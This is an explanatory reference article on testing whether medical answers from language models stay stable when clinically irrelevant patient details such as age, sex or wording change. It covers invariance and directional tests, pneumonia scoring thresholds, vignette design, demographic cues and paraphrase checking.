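# Testing whether medical answers from language models stay the same when clinically irrelevant details change

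## What the test is and where it comes from

A language model that gives medical advice should give the same advice to two patients whose cases differ only in a detail with no bearing on the decision. Researchers test this by changing such a detail in a vignette, a short written description of a patient, and comparing the model's answers before and after. For example, a vignette might describe a 34-year-old man who twisted his ankle on a kerb yesterday. The outer side is swollen, he can walk on it with a slight limp, and pressing on the bones around the ankle does not hurt. The model must choose between the emergency department today, a doctor's appointment this week, and rest at home. A second version changes only his age, to 37.

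If the model recommends rest at home both times, the pair of answers is stable. If it recommends rest at home when the patient is 34 but the emergency department when the patient is 37, the pair is unstable. This change is called a flip, meaning that the final answer to the edited version differs from the final answer to the original. Only the recommendation counts, so mentioning ice in one reply and a bandage in the other doesn't make the pair unstable. Unless the case is so borderline that either recommendation would be acceptable, at least one answer in an unstable pair is wrong, and a tester can know this without knowing which one.

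This is an invariance test, which checks that the output stays the same after a clinically irrelevant edit, meaning one that should not change the right decision in that case. Age is an awkward detail to edit, because three years matter at some ages and in some conditions. A directional test checks that the output changes in the expected direction after a clinically relevant edit. Suppose that in a third version the man cannot put any weight on the foot and pressing on the bone is very painful. The recommended urgency should go up, and a model that still recommends rest at home fails. Testers need both kinds of test, because a program that always answers "rest at home" would pass every invariance test.

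### From software testing to CheckList

Both tests come from behavioural testing in software engineering, also called black-box testing. The engineer gives a program inputs and judges it by its outputs, without looking at the code. This method suits language models because outsiders can use many of them only through a company's interface.

The simplest form of such testing requires someone who knows the right output for each input, and often nobody does. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and checking the relation between the two outputs. Suppose a program reports the length of the shortest route between two points in a large network. That length is hard to check directly, but it should stay the same when the tester swaps the start and the destination. If it changes, the program has an error, even though nobody has verified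 either length. The tester has to know the subject well enough to know which relation should hold. In a network of one-way streets, the two lengths can correctly differ, so a mismatch doesn't prove an error. Similarly, a changed medical answer is evidence of an error only if the edited detail is clinically irrelevant.

In some of their examples, the output should change predictably instead of staying the same. In one, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports 25 in sixth place. It should then find 18 in fifth place and 40 in seventh. The faulty program finds neither, so these two follow-up searches expose a bug that the first search did not. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) similarly defines a metamorphic relation as a rule for how outputs should stay the same, or change predictably, when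 the tester transforms the input in a controlled way.

The names "invariance test" and "directional expectation test" come from CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with linguistic abilities such as handling negation or names as rows and types of test as columns. The third type is the minimum functionality test, a set of simple examples with known answers. The researchers tried CheckList on commercial services that rate whether a text is positive or negative, using tweets addressed to airlines. Replacing one place name with another should not change the rating, but Google's service failed on 20.8% of such edits. Adding "You are lame." or a similar insult should not make the rating more positive, but the same service failed this test in 34.6% of cases. In the invariance tests, a changed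 prediction counted as a failure only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1.

None of this required anyone to label the tweets. The method also found faults that ordinary scores had missed. Two research models that beat human accuracy at spotting duplicate questions changed their answers in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the two questions. But a pass proves little by itself. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which applies CheckList to language models, points out that the method checks whether a pair of outputs satisfies the expected relation, not whether either output is correct.

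Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, applied the approach to medicine. They took 9,829 hospital admission notes, changed only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in each, and tested three models that predicted diagnoses and deaths. They did not score the predictions for the edited notes against the hospital records, reasoning that a record shows only one of many courses a patient's care might have taken and may carry the biases of past treatment. The three models scored 84.3%, 84.0% and 82.6% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients who died above patients who survived, but they responded to age very differently. One model's predicted risk of death followed the patient's age closely, while another's hardly changed until the patient was over 90.

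Those were small models that output a probability and no text. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of test on eight large language models, using 166,731 edited notes made from the records of 1,001 intensive-care patients. A typical directional edit raises the heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute, which should raise the predicted risk of death, though nobody can say exactly by how much. Occasionally the expected answer is exact, as in a dosing question that *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reproduces. The right loading dose of heparin, a blood thinner, is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units for a patient who weighs 50 kg, so the answer must become 3,000 units when the weight is changed to 100 kg.

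### How a vignette becomes an answer

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. If the software samples, meaning it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same vignette can produce different answers on different runs.

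Temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is. If option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the options. Say the model gives rest at home 0.6 and the emergency department 0.4. At temperature 2 these become about 0.55 and 0.45, closer to a coin toss. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches 0, the leading option takes everything, and "temperature 0" in practice means always picking the most probable token. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, for instance, used that setting for all fourteen models in their comparison of medical question answering.

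This matters for invariance tests because, at temperature 1, two runs of the model on the *identical* ankle vignette would disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A tester who ran each version once could attribute a changed answer to the three extra years when it was due to random sampling. Temperature 0 removes most of that noise, but the answer can then be a poor measure of how much the model's probabilities changed. An edit that lowers the probability of rest at home from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the answer, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues therefore record both whether the most probable label changes and how far the whole set of probabilities moves.

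Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so an edit to the vignette can affect text much later in the response. One different word near the start of the reasoning ("at 37, he…") may lead to a different line of argument, and the final choice depends on that argument as much as on the vignette.

### Exam questions, triage decisions and two kinds of model

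Much of the testing uses MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and mock exams. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered 12,723 of these questions in English and set aside 1,273 as the test set. One question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination after unprotected sex, lists his examination and laboratory results, and offers four possible causes, of which *Chlamydia trachomatis* is correct. The best method in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores have since risen close to the maximum, and Vals AI's public ranking, *MedQA* (2026), no longer adds new models for that reason. It lists OpenAI's o1 first, at 96.52%.

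Multiple-choice exam questions are convenient for an invariance test because each answer is a letter, so any change is obvious. In real use, however, patients do not supply four options, and when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Their strongest models could also reconstruct about one question in four from its options alone. They say only that this suggests the models had seen some of the questions in training. A model that remembers the answer to a question may well repeat it when the tester changes the patient's age, so exam questions could make models look more consistent than they would be with a new patient.

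Triage decisions are closer to what people ask of a chatbot. Triage means deciding how soon and where a patient needs care, as in the ankle example. The options are ordered by urgency, so a flip has a size and a direction. Moving from rest at home to an appointment is a smaller change than moving to the emergency department, and too little urgency does a different kind of harm from too much. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes tests of this sort. One replaces the clinical term for vomiting blood with "I've been throwing up blood". Another changes the patient's age within the same band of clinical risk, as in the comparison of 34 with 37. The model's urgency rating should stay the same in both.

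The tests cover both general-purpose and medically specialised models. General-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama, are trained on all subjects. Specialised models, such as MedGemma, OpenBioLLM and Meditron, usually start as general-purpose models and are then trained further on medical text or tasks. Some can be compared with a general-purpose model of the same size and basic design. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues, for example, include both Phi4-14B and its medical version, Meditron3-Phi4-14B. Specialised models are often small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, and their medical training can partly make up for their smaller size. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, MedGemma 27B answered 84.7% of questions correctly across four medical question sets combined, ahead of two general-purpose models many times larger.

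### Accuracy, consistency and fairness

Accuracy, consistency and fairness are easy to confuse, partly because a very good model would have all three. Accuracy means that the answer is right, as when the model recommends rest at home for the man with the mild sprain. Consistency means that the answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A model that sends him to the emergency department whether his age is given as 34 or 37 is consistent, though wrong both times. Fairness means that no group gets worse treatment without a clinical reason, so a model that sends men with this injury for an X-ray but tells women with the same injury to rest is unfair.

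High accuracy does not guarantee consistency. Purkayastha and colleagues tested six models on 150 MedQA questions, and MedGemma 27B was the most accurate, at 87.1%. It also changed its answers least often, but they still changed in 16.0% of comparisons when a sentence giving the patient's age, sex and ethnic group preceded the question. That rate is high for such an accurate model, although not all of the changes are errors, because the added sentence sometimes clashed with the case (a 45-year-old introduced at the start of a question about a newborn).

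A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, and then its consistency has little value. When Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues edited vital signs in full admission notes, Meditron3's prediction of whether the patient would die flipped in only 0.6% of cases. But its accuracy on that task was 41%, while predicting survival for every patient would have been 93% accurate, because only 7% died.

Consistency also differs from fairness, though the two are easy to confuse because the usual test for unfairness is an invariance test that changes the patient's sex or ethnicity. A model whose answers flip at random, equally often and equally badly for men and women, is inconsistent without favouring either group. A model can also pass every test that swaps "man" for "woman" and still treat a group worse, for example by underrating symptoms that patients describe in a particular dialect. Ribeiro and colleagues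 ran a simple test of this kind in 2020. The commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman." as neutral, and the researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. One of the research models rated the same sentence pattern negative every time it contained "black" or "gay" and positive when it contained "Asian" or "straight".

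High accuracy doesn't show that a model is fair, either. Vals AI added racial stereotypes to MedQA questions, in wording meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, and o1, its top-ranked model, did significantly worse with the stereotypes of every group tested. These edits went further than naming a patient's race. One described a patient as "hostile or defensive", and Vals AI calls for further testing before anyone concludes that the models are biased. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a study that tried to provoke failures in 11 models with 690 prompts, similarly reports that models built to withstand hostile prompts kept fairly strong accuracy but were less stable when the patient's demographic details changed. To find unfairness, a tester therefore has to record the direction of each change and the group it affects, because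 the number of changed answers would be the same whether the errors affected everyone or only one group.

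## Deciding whether a change is clinically irrelevant

An invariance test depends on the edit being clinically irrelevant. Testers have to justify each edit for the case they put it in and the decision they ask the model to make, because the same edit can be irrelevant in one case and decisive in another. Even for a single patient, it can affect one decision but not another. Testers therefore can't rely on a general rule for each kind of detail, such as that symptoms are relevant and small differences in age are not.

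### Age thresholds in a pneumonia guideline

Pneumonia is a good example because the rules are public and age is part of them. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, advises hospital doctors to combine their judgement with a score called CURB65. An adult gets one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, rapid breathing, low blood pressure, and being 65 or older. At 0 or 1 points, doctors should consider sending the patient home with follow-up from primary care. At 2 points, the options range from hospital-level care at home to admission, and at 3 or more, doctors should consider admission.

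Changing a patient's age from 70 to 73 never changes this score, but the smaller edit from 64 to 65 adds a point. Whether that point matters depends on the rest of the case and on where the doctor works, because primary care uses CRB65, a version that omits the blood test and has different cut-offs. The first column of the table counts the patient's points for everything except age.

| Other points | Hospital score, age 64 → 65 | Advice on place of care | Primary care score, age 64 → 65 | Advice on place of care |
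|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 1 | same | 0 → 1 | changes |
| 1 | 1 → 2 | changes | 1 → 2 | changes |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | changes | 2 → 3 | same |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | same | 3 → 4 | same |
| 4 | 4 → 5 | same | not possible | not possible |

For a patient with no other warning signs, one extra year of age doesn't change the advice in hospital, but in a family doctor's surgery it adds several options, including referral to hospital. The edit can also affect one decision about a patient without affecting another. A confused patient whose hospital score rises from 1 to 2 may need a different place of care, but the standard course of antibiotics is still five days.

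The same guideline has more age thresholds for children. For a child with non-severe pneumonia, the usual dose of amoxicillin rises from 250 mg to 500 mg at age 5, while the course stays at three days. At 12, the dose stays the same but the course lengthens to five days. So changing a child's age from 11 to 12 could be used in an invariance test if the question asks only for the dose, but not if it asks how long to continue the drug. The age bands are not exact, since NICE says that prescribers also consider the child's size and how severe the illness is.

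Changing a patient's age can be clinically relevant if it crosses the starting age for screening. If a programme invites people from the age of 50, changing a patient's age from 49 to 50 affects whether they should get an invitation, while changing it from 52 to 55 does not.

### When a probability should move and a decision should not

Risk from pneumonia rises gradually with age rather than jumping at 65, so a 73-year-old with pneumonia is probably in slightly more danger than a 70-year-old, even though both have the same score. A model isn't wrong to take this into account, but the important question is how much the difference should change its answer.

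Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds of a disease after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a disease affects 2% of patients at one age and 3% at a slightly older age, and one patient of each age has a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10.

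Younger patient: 0.02/0.98 × 10 ≈ 0.204, and 0.204/1.204 ≈ 17%

Older patient: 0.03/0.97 × 10 ≈ 0.309, and 0.309/1.309 ≈ 24%

The gap has grown from one percentage point to about seven. The stated probability should therefore differ between the two patients, and a model that gives both 17% has ignored their ages. But if the right policy is to treat only when the disease is more likely than not, neither patient should be treated, and a model that recommends treatment for the older one has made an error.

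The 50% threshold comes from the consequences of treating. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

When benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. For a treatment whose benefit is four times its harm, the threshold falls to 20%, and it becomes correct to treat the older patient but not the younger one, even though the patients, the finding and the edit are the same. A stronger finding can have the same effect. With a likelihood ratio of 40, the two probabilities become about 45% and 55%, so the patients fall on opposite sides of even a 50% threshold.

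A model's final recommendation must therefore stay the same when the right probabilities for both versions fall on the same side of the threshold. Its stated probability, its reasoning and the order of its less likely diagnoses may change, but those changes must be sensible. In this example, a rise from 17% to 24% is right, while a rise to 60% would be far too large and would also push the recommendation over the threshold. By this standard, the model in van Aken and colleagues' experiment whose predicted risk of death changed with the patient's age was not wrong merely for that reason.

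Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis instead of an action, and these have no fixed threshold. The answer stays the same as long as the leading diagnosis remains more likely than the next one. If it is much more likely, a small change in age should make no difference, but if the two are almost equally likely, the same change can correctly reverse their order. Testers do best to leave out cases this close, because a slight error in estimating the starting risk would determine which answer counts as right.

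### Age as key information

Researchers disagree on whether a change to a patient's age is clinically irrelevant. The *Stress-testing* study changed ages within a clinical risk band and expected the model's answer to stay the same. In *LLM Sensitivity Evaluation Framework for Clinical Diagnosis*, Yan, Fu and colleagues (2025) list age, gender, symptoms and test results as "key medical information". They argue that a model should respond to such information as a physician would.

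The LLMSenEval framework starts from 4,603 MedQA questions that describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis. Software finds the key details by matching patterns and keywords, and the framework then changes or removes each one. It changes an age by raising or lowering it by 20%, so a 10-year-old might become 12. Removing the age turns "2-year-old boy" into "boy". Four physicians and experts helped review the correct answer to every edited question. If no option was still correct, the researchers added "None of the above", and if the edit had made the case contradictory, they added an option saying so.

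This review makes it possible to check how often each kind of edit really mattered.

| Detail | Questions edited | Correct answer differs after a change | Correct answer differs after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4,008 | 4 (0.1%) | 22 (0.5%) |
| Gender | 3,965 | 378 (9.5%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| Symptoms | 3,463 | 2,921 (84%) | 1,068 (31%) |
| Test results | 3,439 | 1,720 (50%) | 411 (12%) |

Changing the age was irrelevant to the diagnosis in 4,004 of 4,008 questions, according to the researchers' own annotation. The label "key information" therefore hardly ever predicted whether a change in age should change the answer, although it is a reasonable description of age in medicine. The label was also unreliable for symptoms, since 542 of the symptom changes did not alter the correct diagnosis.

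The numbers apply only to diagnosis in exam questions, and Yan and colleagues note that these questions contain information experts have already selected as useful. A question that gives a distinctive rash and a positive blood test may be answerable without the patient's age, but other decisions about the same patient might depend on it. For example, raising a patient's age by 20%, from 60 to 72, could leave a diagnosis of pneumonia unchanged but add a point to the patient's CURB65 score.

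The experiment covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 7B, all at temperature 0. Changing the age shifted the models' accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.47 percentage points on questions whose correct answer stayed the same. Removing the age lowered accuracy for all five, by 0.23 points for GPT-3.5 and by 1.20 points for GPT-4, the largest drop. These effects are small, but they don't limit how many individual answers could have changed, because accuracy stays level when about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

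The experiment was meant to measure sensitivity to age but tested almost entirely invariance to it, so the results show even less about whether the models respond to age when it matters. On the four questions where a changed age altered the correct answer, GPT-4 got two right, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 got one each, and the other two models got none. On the 22 questions where removing the age altered the answer, Claude 3 got one right and the other four models got none.

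Some tasks require a model to include patients' age group in every case. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) had models summarise groups of medical studies on children, adults or older adults, and measured how much of the age information was kept. Doctors may use such a summary for many decisions, including some that depend on age, so leaving out the age group is an error even when nobody yet knows which decision it would affect.

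### Vignettes written for the purpose

Testers can make an edit clinically irrelevant by writing a vignette in which the standard of care, the treatment doctors generally accept as right, does not depend on the detail they plan to change. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, took 19 such vignettes from earlier studies of bias among doctors in cardiology, emergency medicine, rheumatology and dermatology. In May 2023 they gave the vignettes to ChatGPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, varying the patient's gender, race and ethnicity, and socioeconomic status. Large groups of clinicians had already answered the same vignettes, so the researchers could compare the chatbots' answers with theirs.

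The clinicians' answers also show how hard it is to write a vignette like this. For severe acne, both chatbots ranked the drug isotretinoin first for a man but not for a woman. Clinicians also recommended it more often for a man (42.6%) than for a woman (about a quarter). Isotretinoin causes serious birth defects, so whether the patient could become pregnant matters to the prescription, whatever the writers of the vignette intended. Bias may also explain part of the gap, but the percentages alone are not enough to separate it from sound medical reasoning.

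Another vignette asked about thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves blood clots. One chatbot recommended it for a White man but not for a Black or Hispanic man. Among clinicians, 52% recommended it for a Black man and 48% for a White man. Because clinicians were so evenly divided, this is a borderline case, and a changed answer doesn't prove an error even if race is irrelevant. It would still be unfair if the chatbot reliably favoured White men. But Kim and colleagues saved only the first response to each version, so we don't know whether the chatbot would have given the same answers on a second run.

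A third vignette asked how likely the patient was to have coronary artery disease. As the Bayes example shows, that probability may properly differ between men and women. But one chatbot judged the disease likely in a White woman and unlikely in a Black woman with the same symptoms, which is hard to defend. If a vignette is written to have a single standard of care, a tester can expect the same treatment recommendation for each version of the patient, but a tester who asks about likelihood needs a separate argument for expecting the same answer.

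### Filters and physicians

Writing vignettes by hand is slow, and 19 vignettes is a small set. It is faster to collect existing cases and discard those in which the edit might matter clinically. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, did this before swapping or removing patients' gender. Their software dropped every case that contained a word from a list of gender-specific terms. Of their 100 cancer cases, only 59 have a version with the gender swapped, while all 100 have versions in a different tone. The filter probably explains the gap, since cases of breast, prostate, ovarian and cervical cancer would contain such terms.

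An example from Yan and colleagues' dataset shows what happens without a filter. The original question describes a 14-year-old girl whose periods have been irregular since they began six months ago, and the correct answer is normal development. The swap changes the patient to a 14-year-old boy with irregular periods, and the correct answer becomes that the question contains inconsistencies. A word list would easily catch this case but could miss the acne case, because a description of severe acne need not mention pregnancy or anything else specific to women.

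Age is harder to filter than gender, since almost any word in a vignette can make age clinically relevant. The software would need every age threshold in every guideline that might apply, and the pneumonia guideline alone has thresholds at 5, 12 and 65. Strict filtering also removes the patients for whom sex or age matters most, so the remaining cases may be simpler than those a model would handle in a clinic.

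Physicians can judge whether an edit is clinically irrelevant in cases that a word list can't settle. Gourabathina and colleagues recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. For each unedited case, they took the majority answer of three physicians as the correct recommendation. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent. The researchers also ran part of their analysis only on clinician-stable cases, in which the majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit.

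They warn, however, that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not show that two versions are clinically equivalent. One of their questions was whether the patient needed to see someone in person, and a clinic, an urgent care centre and an emergency department all counted as "yes". If an edit changed what the patient needed from a clinic visit next week to the emergency department today, the physicians would still answer "yes". A tester who wants the model to make a more specific decision therefore has to ask the physicians a more specific question.

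Physicians also disagree by chance. In this study, individual physicians matched the majority answer on unedited cases 90.5% of the time. If each physician independently gave the right answer 90% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong in 2.8% of cases (the chance that at least two are wrong, 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Two separate panels of three would then disagree about 5% of the time even if they read identical vignettes. Some irrelevant edits will therefore look relevant, but having more physicians read each case would reduce these errors.

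Asking more physicians would not remove a bias they share. If doctors tend to undertreat women with a certain condition, changing the patient's sex will change the majority answer, and a tester who relies on that answer will class the edit as relevant. The test then leaves out the cases where the model might have learned the same bias. It helps to ask physicians directly whether the detail should affect the decision, and why, because others can check their reasons against guidelines or medical evidence.

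### Plausible patients

An edit can be irrelevant to the decision and still produce something that no doctor or patient would write. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested whether medical answers hold up when the input changes. Two physicians judged whether each study's tests were plausible, meaning that they resembled something a practising clinician might ask in routine work. They rated the tests as plausible in 11 studies, implausible in 19, and mixed in 3. Expert involvement did not ensure plausibility, since only 8 of the 19 studies that reported it used plausible tests.

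Most of the implausible studies had little to do with irrelevant details. Fifteen of the 19 depended on an intent to mislead, for example by asking a model to explain why a wrong answer is right. Three used material that no clinical process would produce, such as notes with the medical terms replaced by a placeholder. The last was MedPerturb, an earlier dataset of gender and tone edits by Gourabathina and others. The reviewers coded it as "attribute mutation", their term for swapping a basic fact about the patient, such as sex. They accept such a change only if the text presents it as a correction or an update over time.

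On a strict reading, this rule would also exclude the ankle case from the start of this reference, unless a nurse corrected the man's age from 34 to 37 partway through. That seems the wrong standard for an invariance test. The model isn't shown the swap, because it receives the vignettes about a 34-year-old and a 37-year-old in separate sessions, and both are ordinary patients. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their coding is partly subjective. Their objection applies more strongly to a test that tells the model to swap the gender.

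A better requirement is that each version, read alone, describes a patient who could exist. The boy with irregular periods does not meet this requirement, and neither does the newborn introduced as a 45-year-old in Purkayastha and colleagues' test. They describe their added sentences as deliberately artificial and say the resulting rates do not estimate how often answers would change in real use.

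## Making the edited versions and checking them

Once testers have chosen an edit, they have to make it without changing anything else in the text. The table shows the common methods, applied to the ankle vignette.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one field in a template | Age: 34. Sex: male. Problem: twisted ankle. | Age: 37. Sex: male. Problem: twisted ankle. |
| Add a sentence in front | A man twisted his ankle on a kerb yesterday. | The patient is 37 years old. A man twisted his ankle on a kerb yesterday. |
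| Have a language model rewrite the text | The outer side is swollen, but he can walk on it with a slight limp. | He is able to walk, limping slightly, and has swelling on the outer side of the ankle. |
| Add typing errors | Pressing on the bones does not hurt. | Presing on the bones does not hrut. |
| Change the format | He is 34 and his ankle is swollen. | Age: 34 / Ankle: swollen |

Replacing a field is the simplest method, because a program only has to put a new value in a fixed place. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues did this in short templates that listed only demographic details and vital signs, and also in full admission notes. A template makes it easy to attribute a changed answer to the edit, but it gives the model little information about the patient. In a full note, the software first has to find the value to replace. The researchers used a language model to extract the vital signs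 and corrected by hand the roughly 5% of values that were wrong.

Deleting a field is riskier than changing it, because deletion also shortens the text. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) tested whether irrelevant mentions of a rash affected diagnoses. Some versions deleted the skin fields, some marked them as unspecified, and others replaced them with unrelated administrative text. If the diagnosis changes even with the administrative text in place, the shorter length can't be the reason. In hernia cases, removing the skin fields could move a model's diagnosis away from skin diseases and allergies and back towards hernia.

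Adding a sentence in front of the case takes even less work, since the software doesn't need to find anything in the text. But Purkayastha and colleagues put "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" and five similar prefixes in front of a question that described no patient and asked about the statistics of a lymphoma study. MedGemma gave the same answer with all six prefixes and with none, but that is weak evidence about how it answers questions about patients.

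A prefix also lengthens the text, moves the demographic detail to the front and can break the grammar. Any of these changes could affect the answer. Comparing the prefixed versions with each other mostly avoids this problem, because their length and order are nearly the same. A neutral opening such as "A patient seen in clinic today presents with" would also work as a control.

A language model can rewrite a whole vignette in another style, as in MedPerturb's changes of tone, but it may also change the facts. For example, the new version of the ankle vignette might leave out that pressing on the bones does not hurt. That finding makes a fracture less likely, so without it the right advice might be to see a doctor. A rewrite in everyday language could turn "syncope" (fainting) into "felt faint". Even typing errors can change the facts, since swapping two digits turns 15 mg into 51 mg.

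### Cues that contradict the edit

Changing the stated age leaves every other clue to the patient's age in place. If a tester changes a woman's age from 70 to 30, she may still be "retired" in the vignette, and a patient changed from 20 to 60 may still arrive with "her college roommate". A model might change its answer because the case no longer makes sense, which would make it look less stable than it is. Or it might keep its answer because the other clues still point to the original age, which would make it look more stable than it is. A small edit, such as 34 to 37, causes fewer contradictions, although it would still conflict with a birth year elsewhere in the note.

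A clinical note can still contain clues to a patient's race after the words that state it are deleted. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nursing notes on nearly 58,000 patients from two hospitals and deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". They then trained models to predict from the notes whether a patient was Black or White. Given notes on one Black and one White patient, the best model could tell which was which 83% of the time at one hospital and 78% at the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The 42 physicians they surveyed could not accurately predict race from the edited notes.

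Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia, but others came from the way nurses wrote. Adding a remark about a "loving and caring" family to one note changed the model's prediction from Black to White. Adam and colleagues also cite earlier work that found age and gender easier to predict from notes than race. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple program could predict a patient's race better than chance from summaries written by language models, even though the summaries rarely named it. The program probably relied on details such as other illnesses, medications and social history. A model may therefore detect a contradiction in an edited note that a reviewer missed.

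### Different cues for the same group

A tester can signal a patient's group in several ways, and the choice affects the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues in 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. In one health question, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The researchers indicated that the user was a Black man by saying so, by giving his name as Tyrone, or by putting an earlier conversation about a Cadillac Escalade before the question. For the fourth cue, which signals only race, they translated the question into African American Vernacular English, changing "I have had" to "I done had".

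They chose questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got more "yes" answers or higher salaries. Those eight must include at least two of the three health combinations. A tester using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

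One reason is that a cue changes more in the prompt than the user's implied group. Dialect also changes grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds length and a new topic. OLMo 2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers, so OLMo 2 was apparently responding to the wording itself.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six cues on seven models and found that the choice of cue matters for age too. The models told older users to seek medical care over 10 percentage points more often than younger ones, but only when the prompt stated the age outright. Names and earlier conversations typical of an age group did not have this effect.

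The position of the cue also mattered. Across age, gender and race, stating the detail in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. A name in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the conversation, did so in only one. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request for a personalised answer. This is more of a concern for patients' messages than for doctors' notes, which normally state the patient's age anyway.

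### Comparing texts and testing their meaning

The simplest check is a text comparison. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used GNU diff, a program that lists the differences between two files, and sent anything unexpected to a person for review. For the ankle pair, diff should show only that "37" has replaced "34". This works well for replaced fields and prefixes, but a rewrite changes nearly every sentence, so the list can't show whether the meaning is the same. Diff also misses a leftover "retired", because that word appears in both versions.

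To check rewrites, testers can use a language-inference model, which judges whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They need to check both directions. If a rewrite of the ankle vignette leaves out the limp, the original still entails the rewrite, but the rewrite no longer entails the original. If the rewrite adds a bruise, the original no longer entails the rewrite. Measuring how similar two texts are is less reliable, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score.

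Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, built a test around this check. They took 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, the question set from Yan and colleagues' study, and had GPT-4o mini reword each one in ten ways. The model expanded or introduced abbreviations, switched between clinical and everyday language in both directions, reordered sentences, and changed active verbs to passive. It also reframed the question, changed the documentation style or the format, and cut redundant words. They told the model not to change clinical facts, such as doses, negations, timing or the side of the body. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

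Three inference models compared each of the 2,000 rewrites with its original. To approve a rewrite, a model had to give entailment a probability of at least 0.85 in both directions and contradiction a low probability. Each rewrite needed approval from at least two models, and 1,776 passed. Two language models acting as judges then rejected 23 of these. A clinician who had not seen the judges' verdicts also read the rewrites and rejected 15. The clinician then reviewed the judges' rejections and reinstated eight, leaving 1,761 rewrites in the final set.

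The clinician read only rewrites that had passed the inference check, so it isn't clear how many of the 224 that failed were also sound. If the inference models tended to reject rewrites whose wording was furthest from the original, the final set is too easy and the results understate how often rewording changes an answer.

The researchers tested 16 small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took each model's highest-probability option as its answer, so there was no random sampling. The average flip rate ranged from 7% to 17%, depending on the model and question set. But each question had up to ten rewrites, and for 15% to 37% of questions a model was right on some versions and wrong on others. Reframing the question and switching to everyday language caused the most flips, while abbreviations and passive verbs generally caused fewer.

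Nine of the models were medically specialised. The researchers compared seven of them with general-purpose models of the same family and size on both question sets. Only one of the 14 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in flip rate. In that comparison, the medical version of Qwen2.5-7B flipped 5.2 percentage points more often than the general version on MedQA. Even if no pair truly differed, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴, treating the tests as independent), so this is weak evidence that medical training makes a model less stable.

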